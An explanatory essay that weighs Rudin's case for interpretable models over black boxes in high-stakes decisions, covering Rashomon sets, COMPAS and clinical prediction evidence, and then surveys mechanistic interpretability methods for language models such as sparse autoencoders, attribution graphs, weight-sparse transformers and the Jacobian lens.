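People often assume that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls this a myth, at least for data whose variables already have a clear meaning. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. She argues from three premises:

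1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates it, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases.
2. For most problems with meaningful variables, an interpretable model can predict about as well as the best black box.
3. When a decision can seriously harm someone, a flaw that nobody notices costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable model.

She concludes that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She proposes a rule against using a black box for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

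Rudin argues that an explanation that agreed with the black box in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that almost always agrees may rely on different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The objection applies less to SHAP values, which only average the model's own output. Rudin suggests calling such results summaries of predictions instead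 of explanations.

COMPAS also shows how flaws go unnoticed. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. The score ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

The argument depends most on the claim about accuracy, because a court or hospital might reasonably refuse an interpretable model that made many more mistakes. Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

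An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing the share of misclassified training cases plus a penalty λ for each rule. When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found this one in under a minute.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Breiman called the existence of many almost equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a class for which

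training loss of f ≤ training loss of the best model + θ

where θ is a small margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model misclassifies 28% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 29%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

When more models are nearly as good as the best one, a simple model is more likely to be among them. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models and a simpler class behaves like a random sample of 500 of them. If 1% of the 100,000 are nearly as good as the best, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.7%. If only 0.1% are, the chance is about 61%.

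Semenova and her co-authors admit that nobody would choose a simple class at random, so they also give a more realistic version. They assume that every complex model has a simple model within a certain distance of it, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower one that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set contains every model within that distance of some complex model, it must also contain the simple neighbour. A larger set can therefore contain simple models even if they only roughly approximate complex ones. But this applies only to problems where simple models do come close enough. "Simple" also means only that the model belongs to a smaller class, which does not guarantee that a person can read it.

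Noise in the outcomes enlarges the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Suppose one model would be wrong in 5% of cases and another in 10%, but chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. An error rate of e becomes 0.2 + 0.6e, so the two rates become 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, and more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. The error rates are also harder to measure. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the better model's error rate rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

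Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this greater variability makes training error a worse guide to true error, so analysts who check their models on held-out data see overfitting and switch to a simpler class. In that class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. The researchers proved this last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets. Their explanation does not require the truth to be simple. It depends on the amount of data, because overfitting becomes less of a problem as the sample grows, so a simple model that matches a complex one on 1,000 cases may not match it on a million.

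*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a 23-variable loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model predicted defaults with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and the accuracy of each varied by about 2 points across test sets. The most accurate, at 73.8%, was a readable model that combines several small risk scores. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organizers had not expected an interpretable model to do so well.

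### Reoffending, family outcomes and clinical risk

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS did with 137. They also asked 400 people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend, giving each person short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) repeated the human test with nearly identical results, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets.

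This is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from COMPAS's many inputs, but it is a weak test of complex models in general. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS without using a standard machine learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the company published it.

The Fragile Families Challenge is a better test because the participants could use any method. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams worked with data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, for half of the families and had to predict them for the others.

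The organizers measured accuracy by R², the proportional reduction in squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, so typical errors were about 11% and 2.5% smaller than those from predicting the average. The best entries were only somewhat better than a regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome. This regression beat many of the entries. Although the teams used a variety of methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

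Noise is the likely reason, but the amount of data may also matter. Only about 2,100 families had known outcomes, too few to learn many weak patterns among thousands of variables. The challenge cannot show whether complex models would predict better than simple ones with data on a million families.

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 medical studies published in 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with methods such as random forests and neural networks. The review compares their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. It converts each AUC to log-odds to combine the studies.

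In the review's 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in logit AUC between machine learning and logistic regression was 0.00, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.18. Machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 in the other 137, which had unclear or faulty testing or treated the two methods differently, for example by giving them different variables. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, a lead of 0.34 would put machine learning at 0.85, while the interval from the low-risk comparisons would put it between about 0.77 and 0.83. The low-risk comparisons therefore showed no average advantage for machine learning, but they could not rule out a modest one.

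The typical study in the review had 1,250 patients and eight events per candidate variable, below the rule-of-thumb minimum of ten. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer. The review also left out predictions from images. Its result is a reasonable guide to how the methods of that period performed on small clinical datasets, but not to performance on large hospital databases or with current networks.

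### Tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Boosted trees have long been a standard choice for predicting from tabular data (rows and columns, with one variable per column), but neural networks now compete with them. One of these networks, TabPFN, was trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table's labelled rows and a case to predict, it outputs a prediction without adjusting any weights, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The version released in early 2025 was designed for tables of up to about 10,000 rows.

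*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized datasets, selected from 1,053, and compared 16 models in about 25 million runs. Neural networks trained separately on each dataset, such as TabM and RealMLP, matched or beat boosted trees, as did pretrained networks on small datasets. According to *Position* (2026), the benchmark contains 30 tasks with two possible outcomes, eight with more than two and 13 with numerical outcomes. Models perform best on the benchmark only when developers average many versions with different settings, which makes them even harder to interpret.

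Its official leaderboard does not show how much less accurate a readable model would be. It uses Elo ratings, which are the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to beat it about 64% of the time, but the rating does not reflect the size of each win. A network with an AUC 0.001 higher than its rivals' on every dataset would get the same rating as one with an AUC 0.05 higher. The leaderboard is therefore compatible with the claim by Rudin and colleagues that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data. They note that large differences were so uncommon that other researchers had to assemble special "hard" datasets.

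The most promising readable competitors are generalized additive models. For a yes-or-no outcome, such a model has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a curve that the computer fits to the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of age in predicting reoffending. The risk falls with age and then levels off, which a curve can follow but a straight line cannot. She thinks that Breiman found simple models inaccurate because he considered only linear models and the decision trees of the 1980s. A reader can plot each curve separately and add up a person's score. On the FICO data, an additive model with 11 variables had an accuracy of 72.4%, against 72.3% for boosted trees.

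In an additive model, the effect of one variable on the log-odds cannot depend on another. This limitation is often less serious than it seems. In the earlier table of infection risks, diabetes raised a smoker's risk by more percentage points than a non-smoker's, but an additive model that matched the other three risks would still predict 49% for a smoker with diabetes, close to the 50% in the table. If important interactions remain, the analyst can add terms for pairs of variables, although 23 variables have 253 pairs and each extra term makes the model harder to read.

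Rudin and colleagues advise analysts to measure the accuracy of black boxes first and then try to match it with recent interpretable methods. This seems the right policy, because the evidence for equal accuracy comes mostly from noisy or fairly small datasets, and the difference in accuracy on the analyst's own data matters more than the average difference across other datasets.

Rudin adds that interpretable models are more useful than their accuracy on a fixed dataset suggests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data. Those corrections improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

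### Choosing one model from the set

A large Rashomon set makes it likely that an accurate readable model exists, but also makes the choice of any single one arbitrary. D'Amour (2021) stresses in *Revisiting Rashomon* that models with indistinguishable accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways.

Rudin and colleagues' own results for the FICO data illustrate the problem. They scrambled one variable at a time and divided the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1.00 means the model does not rely on the variable, and 1.18 means scrambling it raises the loss by 18%.

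| | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Each model depends most on a different variable. The share of credit in use is the most important of the three variables in the logistic regression, but someone who read only the additive model might conclude that it has nothing to do with default. The models may disagree partly because the variables overlap, so a model can use one in place of another. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. Two models that each misclassify 28% of applicants could give different answers for up to 56% of them.

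Breiman's solution was to combine many good models into one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, objects that many different combinations may fit equally well. Rudin and colleagues prefer to compute the whole Rashomon set where they can. For data on COMPAS defendants, one program displays the 1,365 best small decision trees. An analyst can choose a tree that agrees with expert knowledge or treats groups more fairly, or can report the range of a variable's importance across all the good models. That range is better evidence about the world than any one tree, but it is less compact.

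This problem means that an accurate, readable model can't be treated as a description of the world, but it weakens Rudin's conclusion much less. A black box is also one choice among many equally accurate models, so using one does not make a decision less arbitrary. If a court uses the list of three rules, a defendant can at least see which rule applied, check the facts and argue that a different rule would be just as accurate.

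### Images, language and proteins

No small model comes close to large neural networks at recognizing objects in photographs, continuing text or predicting how a protein folds. Rudin argues that complex networks do well at vision and language mainly because the right answer in those fields is not random. What a photograph shows determines its label, whereas two defendants with identical records may behave differently. If a complicated rule determines the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny and may contain no simple model. A black box's outputs are also a complicated function with no noise, so a simple model often fails to imitate them even when another simple model predicts the real outcomes as well as the black box does.

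Noise cannot be the whole explanation. The next word in a text is often very uncertain, but large language models predict it much better than small ones do. Conversely, handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have almost no noise, and Rudin and colleagues note that nearly every method does well on them because the classes are so far apart.

A more important difference is whether the inputs already have meaning. The number of previous convictions bears directly on reoffending, and it is available only because police, courts and clerks have turned a series of complicated events into a number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 brightness values, none of which alone indicates whether the picture contains a dog.

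An additive model cannot detect an edge between two pixels. Suppose each pixel is dark (0) or bright (1), and there is an edge if exactly one of them is bright. The model's scores for the two cases with an edge add up to f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1), and so do its scores for the two cases without one. It therefore cannot score both cases with an edge higher than both cases without one. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would let the model detect the edge, but the photograph has about 11 billion pairs, and recognizing an ear takes many more than two pixels.

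In both language and proteins, the effect of each input depends on many others. With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, a table showing how often each token follows every possible pair of tokens would have about 10¹⁵ entries, and it would still ignore everything before the last two tokens. A protein is a string of amino acids of 20 kinds, and two that are far apart in the string may touch when the protein folds. AlphaFold, the neural network that Google DeepMind built to predict the folded shape, has to learn which combinations of amino acids matter.

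A hospital can sometimes use a language model to extract variables such as smoking and diabetes from doctors' notes, then use a logistic regression to predict infections from those variables. People could read the regression and check the variables against the notes, but they could not follow how the language model extracted them.

Rudin describes a similar compromise for images. Her colleagues trained neural networks to recognize birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the researchers had built them from. A person can read the weighted sum, but the similarities come from layers of an ordinary neural network, and nobody chose what those layers measure.

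## Finding readable parts inside a large model

To find out what the layers of a neural network measure, a researcher might begin with its neurons. Each neuron produces one number, called its activation, for every token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that neurons are typically polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. If each neuron responded to only one thing, such as French words or closing brackets, a researcher could label it by reading the passages that activate it most.

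### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more things than it has neurons by assigning each one a direction, which is a pattern of activation across several neurons. Researchers call a direction a feature if it stands for something a person can name. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others.

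*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two dimensions. Suppose that a network has to record which of the colours red, green and blue a sentence mentions, and that it uses three directions 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−0.50, 0.87)

blue = (−0.50, −0.87)

The two neurons identify the colour only together, and neither represents a colour on its own. The first has an activation of −0.50 for both green and blue, and the second has an activation of 0 both for red and for a sentence that mentions no colour.

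The next layer can recover the colours by multiplying the activations by each colour's direction and adding up the results to get a score. If the sentence mentions only red, the scores are 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only red, at full strength. If the sentence mentions red and green, the activations add up to (0.50, 0.87), and both colours come out at half strength. If it mentions all three, the activations cancel out and the information is lost.

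Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive most of the time. If each colour independently appears in 1% of sentences, about 1% of the sentences that mention a colour mention more than one. That share rises to 57% if each colour appears in half of all sentences.

A team at Anthropic trained small networks of this kind in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the networks had to reproduce a list of features f after squeezing it through a smaller number of neurons:

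f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here W holds one direction per feature, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b shifts each score up or down. As the features became sparser, the networks packed more of them into the same neurons, with their directions arranged in shapes such as triangles and pentagons. With five features in two dimensions, each overlaps its two neighbours by 0.31, so a feature with a true score of 1 gives each neighbour a false score of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every score removes the false scores but also lowers the true one to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a network can suppress interference between features but shrinks their real values by doing so.

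Large layers have room for many more features. With 2,048 numbers per token, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so many thousands of features could share a layer if few were active at once. But the Anthropic team thought it very unclear which of their findings would apply to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also notes that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

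### Sparse autoencoders

If a language model's activations are sums of a few features from a long list, it may be possible to work out the list from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train for this purpose, while the weights of the language model stay fixed. Following *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), the procedure in its common form is:

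1. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text and record h, the list of D activations at one layer, for each token.
2. An encoder turns h into K feature values, z = ReLU(Eh + a), where K is much larger than D.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Gz + c. Each column of G is the direction of one feature, and the K directions together form the dictionary.
4. Training adjusts E, G, a and c to minimize the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K), averaged over tokens.

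The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which λ makes stronger or weaker.

Without the penalty, a wide dictionary could rebuild the same activations in infinitely many ways. The three colour directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) could mean one unit of red, two units of red with one each of green and blue, or three of red with two each of the others. The feature values in these three solutions add up to 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty favours red alone. It also makes the values slightly too low. For example, if λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when red is 0.95 instead of 1.

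Training doesn't label the features it produces, so researchers collect the passages in which each feature is most active and look for what they have in common. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the easiest features to label were those that respond to a particular word, which are common in early layers, and those that make the model more likely to output a particular word, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, so the researchers also looked at which tokens each one promotes or suppresses and which other features it connects to. They sometimes started from labels that a program had suggested, but generally found human labels more reliable.

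A label can leave out much of what a feature responds to. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Reading passages that activate a feature is a weaker check on its label than changing the feature's value while the model is running and seeing whether the output changes as the label implies.

Researchers have published large collections of sparse autoencoders for open models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists sets for Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3, but notes that training them for large models still takes a lot of computation. The largest model of stated size that anyone has applied such tools to in 2026 seems to be Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. In February, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that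 it had recorded 3 billion of the model's activations in one night, used them to explore the concepts the model represents, and altered activations while the model was reasoning. This is the company's own account and mainly describes the engineering, and recording a model's activations is much less of an achievement than explaining how the model works.

### Few active features or a short description

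A sparse autoencoder makes a model more complicated by adding features and weights. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a dictionary that replaces 768 activations in one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, with 25,000 features. Its encoder and decoder need about 38 million weights, but only about 65 of the features are active for a typical token. The parsimony is in the number of components used for each input rather than in the whole model, as in a large decision tree that uses only a few of its questions for each patient.

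Reading only the active features makes sense if a person can understand each one separately and add up their meanings. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this independent additivity. If the meaning of each feature depended on which others were active, people would have to study the features in combination, and nobody could do that for 25,000 features, which form over 300 million pairs.

A sparsity penalty alone is a poor guide to how wide the dictionary should be, because a wider dictionary can usually rebuild the activations with fewer active features. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every list of activations in the data. Only one entry is then active at a time, but the dictionary has merely memorized the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations for a given reconstruction error. For each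 token, the description has to state which features are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

(number of active features) × (bits per value + log₂ K)

bits. With 65 active features, 7 bits per value and 25,000 features to choose from, this comes to 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for the 768 activations themselves. The comparison flatters the dictionary a little, since its reconstruction accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations.

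Description length also helps with feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary divides one feature into many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. If features A and B are each active for 10% of tokens, independently, a dictionary with one entry for each has an average of 0.20 active entries per token. A dictionary with separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "both" has 0.19, so a penalty on the number of active entries favors it, although the extra entry adds no information. When each entry is coded separately, stating which ones are active takes 0.94 bits per token with two entries and 0.95 with three, so description length favors the smaller dictionary. If A and B occurred together for 9% of tokens, the dictionary with three entries would need only 0.60 bits, and description length would favor it instead.

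Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained nearly complete digits. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but this small experiment does not show that the shortest description of a language model's activations is also the easiest to read.

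### From features to circuits

A dictionary lists what the activations contain but does not show how the model computes one feature from others. To find out, researchers look for a circuit like the one that closes brackets in Pythia-1B, but made of features instead of whole components. The two main kinds of layer in a language model are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token.

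Ameisen and colleagues replaced a language model's MLP layers with a network called a cross-layer transcoder, and called the result the replacement model. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a wide dictionary and a sparsity penalty, but it predicts the MLP layers' outputs rather than rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers tested replacement models for an 18-layer model on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The best one gave the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts.

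Because of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They add uninterpretable error nodes to make up the difference between the original and reconstructed activations. They also make the attention layers move information exactly as they did in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the adjusted model gives the same output as the original, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

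With these adjustments, the input to each feature is a sum in which every earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a weight fixed for that prompt. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the attention layers moved it.

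About a hundred features are active for each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes that matter least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group related features by hand. For instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D matters in a prompt about an acronym. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful results from using language models to group features, although it covers only one model and 15 reference graphs.

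An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

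In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

The researchers chose their labels and groups before testing them on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the activation of "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features reduced the activation of the features for naming a capital but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed the features for naming a capital directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

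They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, since a memorized sentence about Dallas would not explain why changing the state changes the capital.

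The same method can also reveal a procedure that few people would guess. To calculate 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit along one path, estimates the size of the sum along others, and combines the results to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. They warn against reading too much into the individual digits.

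These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs explained a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also covers a single prompt, unlike regression coefficients, which a doctor can use for every patient. Researchers outside Anthropic can try the method on other models with published weights, using software the company released alongside *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

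### Training with most weights at zero

A circuit made of learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of dictionary as well as the model's real mechanisms. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by training language models to be easier to read. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

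The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two options for the next token. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node (a single neuron or a similarly small part) was held at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

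One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. These nodes are far smaller than the components of the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B.

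Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and classifies the list as nested if the average is high. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full model and dense models of similar ability did make this error. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs supports an explanation more strongly than fitting the examples it was derived from.

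Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense model, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

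Even in these models, interpretation takes a lot of human work. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and still spent about a day interpreting each one by hand. In circuits for more complicated tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

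Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models. In a passage that began with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark to indicate a single mark, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

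### Decomposing the weights

Another approach is to split the weights of a dense model into simpler parts after training. In a small example, a layer turns two inputs into two outputs with a table of weights that is the sum of two simpler tables:

| | Full table | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Second output | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

For the inputs (1, 1), part A gives (4, 4) and part B gives (0, 0). For the inputs (1, −1), part A gives (0, 0) and part B gives (2, −2). Each of these input pairs uses only one part, even though none of the weights in the full table is zero. Part A responds to the sum of the two inputs, and part B to the difference between them.

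A table of weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so a method needs a criterion for choosing one. Gao and colleagues mention two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both look for simple parts, only a few of which causally affect the output for any given input. These methods apply the same kind of parsimony as a sparse autoencoder, but to the model's mechanism instead of its activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats finding a readable set of parts for dense models as unfinished work.

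### Words that a model could say

A sparse autoencoder finds directions first and leaves people to name them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words in the model's vocabulary and look for a direction that goes with each. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. For layer ℓ, it averages these effects over 1,000 prompts:

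Jℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂hℓ

Multiplying Jℓ by the table that converts the final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token. Increasing the activations in that direction tends to make the model more likely to output the token, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context. The method needs no dictionary training, and each direction is already labeled with its token, but it can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens.

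When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the "spider" component of the activations with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the swap with 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fits the new intermediate step in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so in 70%.

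These swaps are more informative than the lens's ability to predict what the model says, which partly follows from how the researchers constructed the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether the "ant" direction might contain some of the direction for "6". Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so this overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside author reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

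The words that the lens finds make up only a small part of the model's activity. About 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of concepts to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many processes in the brain. The lens's results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

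The model uses these concepts for some tasks but not others. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language of the text in a form that the swap does not affect.

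In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each token across a range of layers, but kept those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgments of whether a text was positive or negative. With the directions removed, the model did much better on school-level mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the intermediate steps reduces the need to hold them in the activations.

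## Testing whether an explanation of a large model is true and unique

A labelled feature or a circuit is an estimate. Researchers derive it from a limited set of prompts, and other prompts or method settings might have led to a different result. Explanations of large models therefore need checks similar to those a statistician makes when estimating a coefficient, such as whether the model beats a simple comparison, whether the equation has the right form, whether other values fit equally well, and how much the estimate would vary between samples.

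### Random networks and random dictionaries

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a dictionary's features must reflect something the model has learned if people can label them. The researchers took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks, which had learned nothing. A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per dictionary and used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

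For the largest Pythia model, these judgments were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained one. In a control experiment that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the judgments were close to guessing. The random networks probably did well because they still treat the same word consistently, so a feature can respond only to "dog" and the label "the word dog" will earn a high score.

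Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random networks they remained tied to one or a few. The scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. The experiment therefore shows that a high average score for labels is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained model, but it does not show that they find nothing.

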